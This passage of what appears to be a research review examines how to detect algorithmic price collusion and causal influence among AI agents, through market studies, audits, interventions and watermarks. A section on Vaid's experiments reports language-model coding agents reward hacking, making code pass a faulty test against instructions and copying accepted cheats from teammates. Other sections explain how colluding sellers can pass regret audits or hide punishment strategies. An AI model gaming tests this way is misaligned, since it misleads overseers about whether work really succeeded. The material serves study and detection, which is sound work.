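The last mechanism is what economists usually mean by tacit collusion, which needs no agreement. Suppose each seller earns €10 a day at the high price, €15 on a day when it undercuts the other, and €4 a day during punishment. Undercutting gains €5 and then costs €6 for each day of punishment, so the threat of one day's punishment is enough to deter it.

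Prices can end up above the competitive level even when sellers do not look at each other's prices. In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) simulated pairs of sellers that estimated demand only from their own prices and sales. In their setup, the competitive price is about 1.56 and the collusive price, which maximizes the sellers' joint revenue, is about 2.08. One run ended near the competitive price, one near the collusive price and one in between. Wu and Zeevi prove that prices converge to the competitive level if all sellers keep experimenting enough. They also show that a seller earns more by taking its rivals' prices into account, so they do not regard ignoring rivals as a reliable way to collude.

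The sellers in these simulations still influenced each other. A's price affected how much B sold, and B used its sales to set its next price. B's sales therefore mediated A's influence on B's price, but the price record leaves them out.

*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) looks for coordination among the people who design pricing programs. It simulates two Q-learners under a million combinations of settings. When each designer chose the best settings against the other's, prices ended only slightly above the competitive level. Highly collusive outcomes required the designers to choose their settings jointly. If this also holds outside simulations, a pair of very high prices would be evidence of a common cause, such as one vendor that tuned both programs.

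Sellers can also coordinate without raising their average prices. Suppose two sellers each charge €1.00 on half of all days and €1.20 on the other half. One shopper a day buys from the cheaper seller, or picks at random if the prices are equal. If the sellers choose their days independently, shoppers pay €1.05 on average. If they choose the same days, shoppers pay €1.10 on average, even though each seller still charges each price half the time.

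*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) studies profitable coordination of this general kind. A test that looks only at price levels flags it no more often than it flags honest sellers. In the example, the correlation between the two sellers' prices would reveal their coordination, but sellers who lawfully use the same software or data could produce that correlation too. The paper therefore recommends asking how many independent decision-makers a market contains, a question it says can be answered from public data.

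### A price history is one path

Punishment is especially hard to find in a price record because a threat that works never has to be carried out. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) describes a price trace as one path through a learned policy, which is the rule that assigns a price to every situation, including those that never occurred.

Suppose two sellers can each charge a high or a low price and respond only to the last pair of prices. B might follow any of these policies:

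| Last prices (A, B) | Never reacts | Matches A | Punishes once | Punishes forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | High | High | High | High |
| Low, high | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Low, low | High | Low | High | Low |
| High, low | High | High | Low | Low |

If both sellers have always charged the high price, the trace shows only B's response in the first row. B could respond either way in each of the other three rows, so eight policies for B fit the trace. The same is true for the other seller, so 64 pairs of policies fit. A thousand more days of high prices would not rule out any of them.

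Real sellers sometimes cut prices, which reveals more of their policies. But if A cuts its price because wholesale costs fell, B may be responding to the same fall in costs, so its response may not show how it would react if A undercut it for no outside reason.

In a simulation, researchers can make the missing price cuts themselves. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, trained pairs of Q-learners, forced one to cut its price and recorded how the other reacted. They compared these reactions with those of untrained programs, which behave at random. A reaction that looks like punishment still needs careful interpretation, because Epivent and Lambin, whom they cite, found that trained programs also "punish" price increases, even when they have learned prices below the competitive level.

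Their main question was how timing affects collusion. Each program updated its price at random moments, and the researchers varied how often the two updated together. The programs colluded more when they updated together more often. This effect was strong when each program knew only its rival's average price since its own last update. When the programs could see the rival's current price, collusion persisted even if they rarely updated together. In this model, the risk of collusion is therefore greater in a market where agents can read current prices. Reactions in such a market are also the most likely to happen faster than an outside record can capture.

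### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known evidence from a real market uses Germany's register of petrol prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened to margins after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from the prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a summary by two of the researchers, describe four markers:

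- the number of price changes a day
- the speed of response to competitors' price changes
- the response to changes in the crude oil price
- the response to local weather

For each station and marker, they found the week in which behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two markers changed within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes fell in the summer of 2017, when the software was spreading.

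Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that do not, for example because their managers expect margins to rise. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a brand's headquarters may subsidize the software for reasons unrelated to any one station. The method would fail if brands changed other aspects of their pricing at the same time.

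Adoption raised margins only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. This pattern is good evidence that adoption changed how stations compete, because software that was only better at judging demand should also have helped stations without competitors and stations that were the only adopters in their market.

Estimates of the effect's size have varied. The 2020 working paper by Assad and her co-authors reported a 9% increase in margins, and a 28% increase in two-station markets where both stations adopted. Clark and Ershov's summary of the version accepted for publication gave about 15%, and almost 40% in two- and three-station markets where all stations adopted. The description of a July 2024 webinar by Ershov, hosted by MSI (2024), gave 30% for those same markets. The published abstract describes the pattern without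 percentages. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites the older 28% figure and attributes it to the published article.

The price record also gave some indication of how stations reacted to each other. Once all the stations in a market had adopted, each was more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to answer an increase. Clark and Ershov compare this to punishment or price matching. Part of the finding may result from the method, which identifies adopters partly by their faster response to competitors. The method does not explain the difference between cuts and increases, or the higher margins.

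The record does not show whether competing stations used the same software. If they did, the vendor could be a common cause of their behaviour. Clark and Ershov recommend that authorities take a census of the software each station uses.

### Rental software in the United States

In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) had better information about adoption, which they collected by hand from archived industry surveys, software companies' press releases and building managers' social media profiles. They combined it with yearly rents and occupancy for apartment buildings in the 50 largest metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings used pricing software. Nearly all of these used either YieldStar, owned by RealPage, or LRO, which RealPage bought in December 2017.

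The software could affect rents by helping managers respond to market conditions, or by setting rents that maximize its users' combined profit. Calder-Wang and Kim worked out what each would look like:

| Comparison | Responsive pricing | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Users against non-users in a recession | Lower rents, fuller buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings |
| Users against non-users in a boom | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings |
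| Users with more users of the same software nearby | Rents and occupancy move in the same direction | Higher rents, emptier buildings |

They compared buildings of similar quality in the same metropolitan area. From 2008 to 2010, software users charged lower rents and had fuller buildings than non-users, which is strong evidence of responsive pricing. From 2014 to 2016, software users charged higher rents and had emptier buildings, which both explanations predict.

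The third comparison supported the coordination explanation. Among buildings that used pricing software, those with more nearby users of the same product charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. The number of nearby buildings using the other product had no significant effect. But Calder-Wang and Kim point out that a rise in costs shared by these buildings could produce the same pattern.

They therefore estimated how strongly renters in ten cities respond to rents. From this they calculated what each building's costs must have been if its manager maximized its own profit, or if all users of the same software maximized their joint profit. Under the right assumption, unexplained changes in the calculated costs should be unrelated to certain outside variables. Before the merger, this test favoured the joint-profit assumption for both products. There was no significant evidence of coordination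 between the two products' users, and the result for the merged company was not significant.

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added $25 a month to the average rent for about 4.2 million homes in 2019. The White House's *The cost of anticompetitive pricing algorithms in rental housing* (2024) also tried to isolate this effect and, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*, estimated it at $70 a month. The gap suggests the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction, although the estimates cover different years.

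The direction can also be disputed. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) note in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* that pooling data can change rents even if nobody colludes, because each manager sets its own best price with better information. In both cases the software company connects the buildings, unlike in the German market, where stations can react directly to public prices. Rents alone cannot show what data each recommendation used, but the company's internal records could.

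### Auditing a seller's own record

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, avoid the question of who influenced whom by asking whether a seller priced well given the demand it faced. A competitive seller should cut its price whenever that would bring more profit. A seller that doesn't because it fears retaliation passes up this profit, and its records show the loss even if no one ever retaliates.

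They measure the loss by *calibrated regret*, the most a seller could have gained per round by consistently replacing some of its prices with others:

```
regret = max over σ of the average over t of
         [ (σ(p) − c) · x(σ(p)) − (p − c) · x(p) ]
```

Here p is the price in round t, c is the seller's cost per unit, and x(p) is how much it would have sold in that round at price p, with rivals' prices unchanged. The rule σ replaces prices the seller charged with other prices, for example €9 whenever it charged €10. Hartline and colleagues count a seller as non-collusive if its regret shrinks towards zero over time.

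A simpler measure compares the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned. Hartline and colleagues give an example where it fails. One seller always charges 0.66. The other can recognize buyers who will not pay much, and charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. No single price would earn the second seller more, so by this measure it seems to be competing. But it would earn more if it charged 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66, and calibrated regret detects this.

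For each round, the auditor needs the price, the amount sold, and the probability that the program gave to each possible price. The auditor also needs a plausible range for the seller's costs, but does not need rivals' prices or source code. The probabilities let the auditor estimate sales at prices the seller did not charge in a given round. If the program picks €9 at random in 10% of rounds, the auditor multiplies sales in those rounds by ten to estimate what total sales would have been if the seller had always charged €9.

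This works only if the program sometimes tries every price, and the guarantee requires a great deal of data. The number of rounds that suffices is

```
2 ln(2k²/α) × (k × highest price / margin of error)² × (1/π + 1)²
```

where k is the number of possible prices, π is the lowest probability of any price and α is the accepted chance of error. With ten prices, each tried at least 2% of the time, a margin of 5% of the highest price and α = 5%, this comes to about 1.7 billion rounds. The formula covers the worst case, so a real audit might manage with far fewer, but the method suits fast online markets much better than petrol stations.

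*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes the need for a seller to have tried every price. For untried prices, the auditor assumes the highest sales consistent with the data and calculates the resulting *pessimistic* regret. Sales do not rise with price, so if a seller has tried €9 but not €9.50, its sales at €9 set an upper limit on what it would have sold at €9.50. If the seller has never tried a low price, the auditor has no such limit and may have to assume that a low price would have attracted every customer. The seller then fails the audit unless its regret is low even under this assumption.

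A colluding seller can still pass the refined audit if the auditor overestimates the seller's costs, as the researchers demonstrate with Q-learners. In Wu and Zeevi's example, if both sellers have no costs and charge the collusive price of 2.08, each looks exactly like a competitive seller with a cost of 0.83. An auditor who can rule out costs that high would catch them.

*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* reports another gap, in which sellers coordinate without raising any seller's regret above its level in an honest market. In the example of sellers who alternate between €1.00 and €1.20, each could gain 7.5 cents a day by charging €1.00 instead of €1.20 if they choose their days independently, but only 5 cents if they coordinate. Any regret threshold that clears the independent sellers therefore also clears the coordinated ones.

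The audit judges what happened in one run, so a program that tosses a coin to decide whether to collude passes if the coin comes up "compete". Hartline and colleagues defend this by arguing that no one can tell from observable data what the program would have done otherwise.

### Auditing frozen policies

Eschenbaum and Meylahn's audit examines what programs would have done. It requires access to the pricing policies but not to their code, training data or past prices. The auditor freezes the policies so they stop learning, presents them with every possible combination of recent prices, and records what each would charge next. These responses form a *strategy graph*, in which each combination is a point with an arrow to the combination that would follow.

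With two sellers and three prices, the graph has nine points. In a fully competitive market, every point leads directly to the pair of low prices. In one type of collusive market, the pair of high prices leads to itself, the pair of low prices leads back to the high pair, and the other seven points lead to the low pair, which serves as the punishment. Eschenbaum and Meylahn define five measures of this structure. In each, the "attractor" is the point or cycle where prices settle:

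| Measure | Competitive example | Collusive example | Correlation with collusive profit in trained programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum betweenness: the most points whose paths run through one point outside the attractor | 1 | 8 | +0.67 |
| Attractor in-degree: points that lead directly into the attractor, including itself | 9 | 2 | −0.67 |
| Average number of steps to the attractor | 0.89 | 1.67 | +0.57 |
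| Share of all points in the largest connected part | 1 | 1 | +0.14 |
| Number of attractors | 1 | 1 | −0.13 |

The correlations come from 1,800 pairs of Q-learners. Each learner has 15 possible prices, so each graph has 225 points. Collusive profit is measured on a scale from 0 at the competitive level to 1 at the monopoly level. A correlation of 0.67 means that a measure accounts for about 45% of the variation in this profit, which is enough to select cases for closer inspection but not to establish guilt.

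Much of the variation came from how heavily the programs weighed future profits. Hardly any of the programs that gave the future little weight colluded, and none of the measures was informative for them. Among those that gave it the most weight, the correlation was +0.73 for betweenness and −0.56 for in-degree, but only +0.24 for the number of steps. Betweenness and in-degree also remained informative when Eschenbaum and Meylahn used a different learning algorithm, and when they paired programs that had not trained together.

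Deployed agents would be harder to audit. The graph assumes that a policy always gives the same answer in the same situation, but an agent built on a language model may not. The number of queries also grows quickly. Three sellers with 15 prices and a memory of two rounds have about 11 million combinations. The auditor must also verify that the seller actually uses the frozen policy.

The measures miss one type of punishment. Suppose both sellers in the three-price game charge the high price but would switch to the low price forever after any deviation. The pair of high prices then leads only to itself, and the other eight price pairs lead directly to the pair of low prices. The measures describe only the largest connected part of the graph, which here looks the same as competition. Of the 28 equilibria in this game that the measures classify as competitive, 27 contain a collusive outcome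 hidden in this way. The trained programs rarely learned such strategies, but a designer could write one deliberately. An auditor who also has the current prices can check which part of the graph the market is in, and would find these sellers at the isolated pair of high prices.

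## Interventions and natural experiments

An auditor can experiment on a single program outside the market by feeding invented prices to a frozen policy. An operator can experiment in the live market by randomly changing the actions of its own agent, A. Because nothing else in the market determines these changes, they share no hidden cause with the behaviour of another agent, B. If B's later actions follow the changes more closely than chance would explain, A influences B.

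### Random nudges to a price

Take the two markets with identical price records. In one, B follows A's last price by 80 cents per euro, and in the other both sellers follow hidden demand. Suppose A's operator adds a random nudge with variance 1 to the price its program chooses each hour, and keeps a list of the nudges. The analyst then regresses B's next price on them:

| | B follows A | Both follow demand |
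|---|---|---|
| Slope on the price A's program chose | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Slope on the nudge | 0.8 | 0 |
| Standard error of the nudge slope after 100 hours | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Everything else that moves B's price has variance 1.25 in both markets, so the standard error is √(1.25 / (100 × 1)) = 0.11. A slope of 0.8 is about seven standard errors from zero. Controlling for the price that A's program chose would cut the standard error to 0.07.

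The analyst needs the list of nudges because published prices mix the nudges with A's own price movements. In the demand market, where the true effect is zero, a regression on published prices alone would give a slope of 0.44.

Nudges also deal with drift, because they are drawn at random, independently of the date. They also help when the record skips steps. In the earlier market where each agent responds to the other's last price, the two price series look unrelated in snapshots of every second step. But the list of nudges includes the skipped steps, and B's price at a recorded step rises by 80 cents for each euro of the nudge one step earlier.

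An agent B that cancels A's effect on the price is harder to detect, because the price stays flat whatever A does. The experimenter has to watch B's trades instead. For each extra unit the experimenter nudges A to buy, B sells one more. If A were offsetting B, B would not react to the nudges.

Smaller nudges disturb the market less, but the experiment takes longer. With nudges of about ten cents instead of a euro, reaching the same precision takes 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months. The total cost is about the same, because near A's most profitable price the loss grows with the square of the nudge's size. Each smaller nudge therefore costs a hundredth as much, but the experiment needs a hundred times as many.

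### Information flow under intervention

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, compare this kind of experiment to putting dye in a river. Dye that turns up downstream must have come from the place where someone added it. Noise added to one part of a system works the same way, except that information does not add up as water does, so the added noise does not directly measure how much information flowed before. They therefore define *information flow* through interventions:

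```
flow(A→B | do(S)) = sum over s, a, b of
    p(s) · p(a | do(s)) · p(b | do(a, s)) · log [ p(b | do(a, s)) / q(b | s) ]

q(b | s) = sum over a' of p(a' | do(s)) · p(b | do(a', s))
```

S stands for any other variables the experimenter sets. The formula gives the information A's value would carry about B's if someone set S and then chose A's value at random, with the frequencies A would have once S was set. If S is empty, the flow is 0.51 nats in the market where B follows A and zero in the demand market, while transfer entropy is 0.51 nats in both.

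The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose two sellers swap prices every day, so that one is always high and the other low. They may be copying each other's last price, or each may be alternating on its own. Both cases produce the same traces, and transfer entropy is zero in both because each seller's own past predicts its next price perfectly. In an example with this structure, Ay and Polani find an information flow of one bit if the agents copy each other and zero if they don't. Forcing one seller's price for a day would distinguish the two cases.

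Information flow depends on how much A's price usually varies. If its variance were 0.05 instead of 1.25, the flow would drop to 0.03 nats, although B would still respond by 80 cents per euro. The choice of S matters too. Suppose two sellers always cut their prices on the same news, and a third cuts only if exactly one of them does. The news has no effect on the third seller, but if someone held one of the first two fixed, the news would determine whether the third cuts. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues consider information flow an unsatisfactory measure of causal strength in *Quantifying causal influences* (2012). They prefer to measure how far cutting the link between two variables shifts the joint distribution of all the variables.

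An investigator who can't intervene may still want to know when transfer entropy is a fair substitute. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, compared the two on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and its two neighbours' states. For the influence of each cell on the cell to its right, they found:

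| Measure | Bits |
|---|---|
| Information flow | 0.523 |
| Transfer entropy, 16 past steps of the receiving cell | 0.080 |
| The same, also conditioning on the other neighbour | 0.193 |
| Conditioning on the other neighbour, but with only one past step | 0.521 |

Much of the row repeats a regular pattern. With 16 past steps, a cell's own history predicts that pattern almost perfectly, so its neighbour seems to contribute nothing, even though changing the neighbour would change the cell. A long history is right for measuring what A adds to a prediction, but to approximate a causal effect, Lizier and Prokopenko recommend conditioning on exactly the past states that directly determine the next one.

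The close match between 0.521 and 0.523 depends on knowing the rule's inputs and recording all of them. It fails when demand is hidden or when the trace lacks the crucial combination of circumstances. Lizier and Prokopenko give the example of a short circuit that causes a fire only near flammable material. If the two never occur together in the data, except when something else also starts a fire, transfer entropy can miss the link. In *A unified theory of information transfer and causal relation*, Tian, Hou and colleagues (2022) state more generally that the conditioning variables must make observing A equivalent to setting it.

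### Cheating through a shared record

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports the largest set of experiments on influence through a shared environment. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents built on six commercial models. Vaid preregistered them, fixing the design and analysis in writing before collecting the data.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions told agents not to get around the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made its code pass the faulty test anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected. In the team experiments, agents could open a file showing the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The file usually labelled each submission as accepted or rejected.

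In live teams, 94% of agents cheated after an accepted cheat appeared in the file, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid did not assign this exposure, since teammates produced the file's contents. The 4% is a doubtful baseline, because 33% of agents had cheated in the first round, when the file was empty. Teams without a cheat seem more likely to have been working on problems that seldom led to one than to have been discouraged from cheating by seeing honest work. In another experiment, agents cheated more after seeing six honest teammates fail (14%) than with an empty file (0%).

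Other experiments assigned the exposure by planting submissions in the file. Each condition used new sessions of the same model, so apart from chance, the groups differed only in what the file contained. With gpt-5.6-luna, the model in the live teams, 44% of agents cheated when the file contained no cheat and 96% when it contained one accepted cheat. The same change took gpt-4.1 from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

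For gpt-5.6-luna, the assigned contrast is 52 percentage points, compared with 90 in live teams. The 38-point gap is only a rough guide to the bias because the experiments also differed in other ways. Influence was still large after Vaid removed the bias.

Vaid also assigned the exposure in the experiment on new tasks. Agents solved one problem with either an accepted cheat or an empty file in view, then a second problem with an empty file. On the second problem, 70% of the agents that had seen the cheat cheated, compared with 32% of the others. Part of the effect may come from the agents' own cheating on the first problem. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the influence probably passed through the conversation history.

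The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents. Agents did not choose their neighbours, so homophily cannot explain the difference. But neighbours worked on the same problem, which might explain some of it, because cheating rates differed greatly between problems. On one of the two problems that Vaid used, none of 3,055 agents cheated. An agent that cheated early may also have led its neighbours to cheat. If it then cheated again, it would have counted as an agent with a cheating neighbour.

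Vaid did assign whether the planted honest agents in a network posted warnings about the faulty test. These were the main contrasts:

| Contrast | Share that cheated | Exposure assigned? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted cheat against only honest work, live teams | 94% against 4% | No |
| One planted accepted cheat against none, gpt-5.6-luna | 96% against 44% | Yes |
| New task after an accepted cheat, against after an empty file | 70% against 32% | Yes |
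| Cheating neighbour against none, networks | 44% against 2% | No |
| No warnings against warnings, networks after three rounds | 30% against 12% | Yes, by network |

The assigned contrasts are averages, and do not settle whether a particular agent would have stayed honest without the exposure.

Outside the laboratory, exposure is rarely random. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses the message board that OpenAI's test agents shared in July 2026. Agents were unlikely to find it unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. Comparing agents that read the board with agents that didn't would therefore overstate its influence.

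### Outages, restarts and staggered updates

Sometimes an accident does the experimenter's work. Suppose the company that hosts A has occasional outages, and during each one A's price gets stuck €2 above where it would have been. If B's price is €1.60 higher an hour later, the effect of A on B is 1.60 / 2 = 0.8. Economists call the outage an *instrument*. It has to meet three conditions:

- It changes A's behaviour.
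- It is unrelated to any hidden common cause, such as demand.
- It reaches B only through A.

A forced restart of A's server can serve the same purpose. So can a staggered update, in which a vendor moves its customers to a new model a few at a time. If the vendor updates customers in order of customer number, the timing is unrelated to market conditions, and B's behaviour should change when A gets the new model if A influences B. An update that reaches A and B at the same time fails the third condition.

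These conditions are hard to meet even with real outages. *AIDA* (2026) records 709 disruptions at 17 AI vendors and compares them with automated trading on the Ethereum blockchain. During OpenAI outages, the creation of new private trading contracts fell to 0.68 times its normal rate. This result did not change after controlling for same-day outages at cloud providers, which might have slowed developers directly. But arbitrage trading by existing bots stayed at 0.99 times its normal rate across all vendors' outages. An outage might therefore help show how newly released bots affect others, but it's a poor instrument for trades by existing bots because it doesn't stop them.

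Instruments that barely change A's behavior can give misleading estimates. If an outage raises A's price by only ten cents, and B's price rises by five cents for an unrelated reason, dividing B's change by A's gives a spurious effect of 50 cents per euro.

The other danger is that an outage coincides with another event that affects behaviour. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) describes trading agents whose system could not carry out their automatic exits from 13 to 25 August, a period that included the largest upward move in the sample. If a rival had changed its trading during that time, an observer could not tell whether it was reacting to the impaired agents or to the rally. Many short outages at unrelated times would be far more useful than one long one.

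Agents' memory also affects the calculation. Suppose B's price depends on A's last price and on half of B's own last price:

```
B(t) = 0.8 A(t−1) + 0.5 B(t−1) + noise
```

If an outage holds A's price up by €1 for many hours, B's price eventually rises by 0.8 / (1 − 0.5) = €1.60. This is the correct long-run effect, but it is twice the immediate effect of €0.80. *Identifying Causal Effects using Instrumental Time Series* (2022) develops ways to correct for the past so that instruments can be used on series that depend on their own earlier values.

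### The Moltbook shutdown

Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, went offline after a security breach on January 31, 2026. *The Moltbook Illusion* uses the shutdown, which it puts at 44 hours, to check a method for telling which agents acted on their own and which had humans prompting them.

The method relies on the timing of posts. Many Moltbook agents run on software that wakes them at regular intervals of four hours or more, whereas a person can prompt an agent at any time. For each agent with at least five posts, the study divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. An agent that posts every four hours scores 0, and one that posts at completely random times scores about 1. The study classified 9,838 agents:

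| Score | Interpretation | Share of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

When the forum came back online, every agent needed new login credentials from its owner. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. The study treats this as confirmation that the timing scores detect human involvement.

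The shutdown weakens this check because it makes agents' posting look irregular. The study's calculation removed only gaps of less than a second. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for two weeks, apart from a single 44-hour gap, would score slightly above 1.0 and count as human-influenced. Any agent that was active before the shutdown and came back quickly has such a gap.

An autonomous agent can score high even without a shutdown. Each time the agent wakes, the software lets it decide whether to post. If it posts with probability p at each waking, independently of the others, its score is √(1 − p). It would have to post on more than three quarters of its wakings to count as autonomous.

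The paper's account of events is also inconsistent. It gives the overall share of irregular agents as 36.9% in one place and 54.8% in another. Its start and end times for the shutdown are about 68 hours apart. It says that human-operated agents returned first, but it also says that autonomous agents resumed first, which it uses to explain why the autonomous share rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after. It treats both claims as support for the method. No independent labels exist to settle which group returned first. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which analyses 61 days of Moltbook data, says it cannot determine whether a given agent is autonomous, since the forum does not verify this.

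*The Moltbook Illusion* also compares topics before and after the shutdown. Anti-human posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06% of the total, which it attributes to human operators no longer promoting them. Talk of consciousness fell by a factor of 2.5, from 10.2% to 4.0%. But the phrase "my human", which Moltbook's instructions to agents encouraged, fell by a factor of 3.9, so large drops were not limited to topics that people were pushing. The drops could also have come from novelty wearing off or from a change in the agents, since many of those posting after the shutdown were new.

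The shutdown has a more basic problem as evidence of influence between agents, because it stopped all of them at once. Some agents lost their usual partners for longer than others, so the order in which agents returned could in principle serve as an instrument, but that order depended on their owners. Promotional posts rose from 20.1% to 28.0% after the restart, which suggests that owners with something to sell came back sooner. Their agents would have posted differently regardless of what other agents did.

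### Randomness added in advance

An operator who expects questions about an agent's influence later can build an experiment into the agent's normal output, most simply by marking each post. If agent A includes a random string of five letters in each post, there are nearly 12 million possible strings, so another agent that repeats one almost certainly got it from A, directly or through someone else.

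Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, used marks of this kind in an experiment. They put 24 agents into one group, each running on a large, medium or small model, and filled each agent's memory with a meaningless label assigned to its model. Agents then took turns saying a label to one another. The label the whole group ended up using showed which model had the most influence. In all seven model families, the group most often settled on the strongest model's label. In groups of two models, the group settled on the larger model's label between 67% and 83% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

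The prompts listed every label, so an agent could use a label it had never heard from another agent. A single use of a label is therefore uninformative, though the final consensus is still informative. Including a secret random string in A's post on an open forum would avoid this problem, but an agent that rewrites the post may leave the string out.

A watermark spreads the mark over the whole text. Before writing each word, A's model uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary at random into two halves, and it slightly favours one half. Text from anyone else contains about 50% favoured words. If A's text contains 75% and a quarter of B's text is copied from A, about 56% of B's words would be favoured. That is less than two standard deviations above chance in 200 words, but about four in 1,000. Shared news can't produce this excess, because the key is unrelated to the news. If each agent has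 its own key, the same test also shows whose text B used. Thorough paraphrasing would remove the evidence.

Marks show that content travelled between agents, and analysts can use randomly chosen actions to test whether it affected behaviour. Learning agents already make random choices when they explore. If the operator logs which choices were random, the analyst can compare B's response to A's random cuts with its response to A's random holds. Drift does not bias this comparison because chance alone determined whether A cut or held, regardless of the date.

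An agent that explores 2% of the time makes about 240 random choices in 12,000 rounds. With 120 cuts and 120 holds, the standard error of the difference in B's behaviour is at most 6.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect strong influence but not weak influence. Agents built on language models also choose partly at random, and that randomness can serve the same purpose if the log contains the probability of each action.

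### Reruns with one agent removed

Operators who can copy the environment can run it again without A. *CrashGym* (2026), a simulated market for studying crashes, does this with individual trades. Each experiment compares eight runs that include a particular trade with eight that omit it but use the same random seeds. Another experiment compares the control runs with themselves and should find no difference.

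Reusing a random seed does not make a language model's output repeatable, however. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates AI companies, a regulator, the media and other participants, and removes one component at a time. Without reports of safety incidents, the leading company ended with 78% to 82% of the market, compared with 59% to 74% in the matched runs. The effects of removing the regulator or the media were small or changed direction, sometimes between runs with the same seed, so the study draws no conclusion from them.

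More runs would help. If market share had a standard deviation of five percentage points across runs, it would take about 50 runs in each condition for an effect of two points to reach two standard errors.

Removing a seller also reduces the number of competitors, so it changes more than that seller's influence on one rival. To test whether seller B reacts to seller A's prices in particular, the experimenter can keep A in the market but show B a recording of A's prices from another run. This cuts the link between them, as Janzing and colleagues suggest, without changing the number of sellers or A's usual range of prices. Showing B a recording from the *same* run, with one price altered, reveals how B responds to that price without A reacting in turn.

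### Consent, spillovers and behaviour under test

Most of these methods need access that an outside investigator lacks. Anyone can open a shop, change its prices and see whether B responds, but that measures the shop's influence on B, not A's. The investigator can change A's prices only with the help of A's operator, who bears the cost and may not want to know whether A influences B. The platform's owner could hide A's prices from B at random hours without either operator's help. This might reduce both operators' sales, so it would still raise the question of consent.

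An experiment in a shared environment also affects agents that aren't part of the experiment. If A's nudge moves C's price and B reacts to C, the slope measuring B's response to A includes the effect through C. The slope is still a valid estimate of A's total effect on B, but it is misleading as evidence of whether B reads A's prices. These indirect effects distort comparisons between groups even more. Suppose half the sellers in a market adopt software that makes them cut prices by €1, and the other half follow with cuts of 80 cents. The two groups then differ by only 20 cents, which hides most of the software's effect. Randomizing whole markets avoids this problem, but it requires many separate markets and the cooperation of everyone in them.

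Agents may also respond differently to a test than to ordinary activity. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents copied 48 of 84 cheats written by other agents, but only 11 of 84 written by the experimenters. A planted post or an odd price can therefore give a poor estimate of how agents respond to each other's ordinary posts and prices. Nudges within A's normal range are less conspicuous, but a learning agent may still adapt to them. If B finds that A's price has become a noisier guide to demand, B has reason to follow A less closely, which would weaken the influence the experiment was meant to measure.

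## Actual causation: which agent's action caused a given event

In Vaid's experiments, 96% of agents running on one model cheated after seeing a planted cheat that had been accepted, but 44% of those that saw none also cheated. Some agents in the exposed group would therefore have cheated anyway, and we can't tell which ones from these percentages.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, distinguishes *type causality*, which concerns general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from *actual causality*, which concerns particular events, such as whether David's 30 years of smoking caused his cancer last year. Investigators of an incident usually want to establish actual causality, such as which agent's trade crashed the price or which agent's entry corrupted the database.

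### Structural models and the but-for test

A structural model consists of variables and equations. The equations determine the values of the *endogenous* variables, such as each agent's actions. The values of the *exogenous* variables, such as a coin toss, come from outside the model, and one particular setting of them is a *context*. The definitions below apply to models without feedback, in which each variable depends only on earlier ones, so the equations have exactly one solution in a given context. Two sellers that react to each other still fit if the model has a separate variable for each seller's price at each time.

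Take the earlier sellers A and B, where B tosses a coin each day. Write 1 for a price cut and 0 for a hold, and let U be the coin:

```
B ignores A:                        B = U
B copies A or does the opposite:    B = A if U = 1,   B = 1 − A if U = 0
```

Suppose both sellers cut today. To work out what B would have done if A had held, an analyst takes three steps:

1. Find the context that fits what happened. Under either rule, the coin must have come up 1.
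2. Replace A's equation with A = 0 and leave everything else alone, including the coin.
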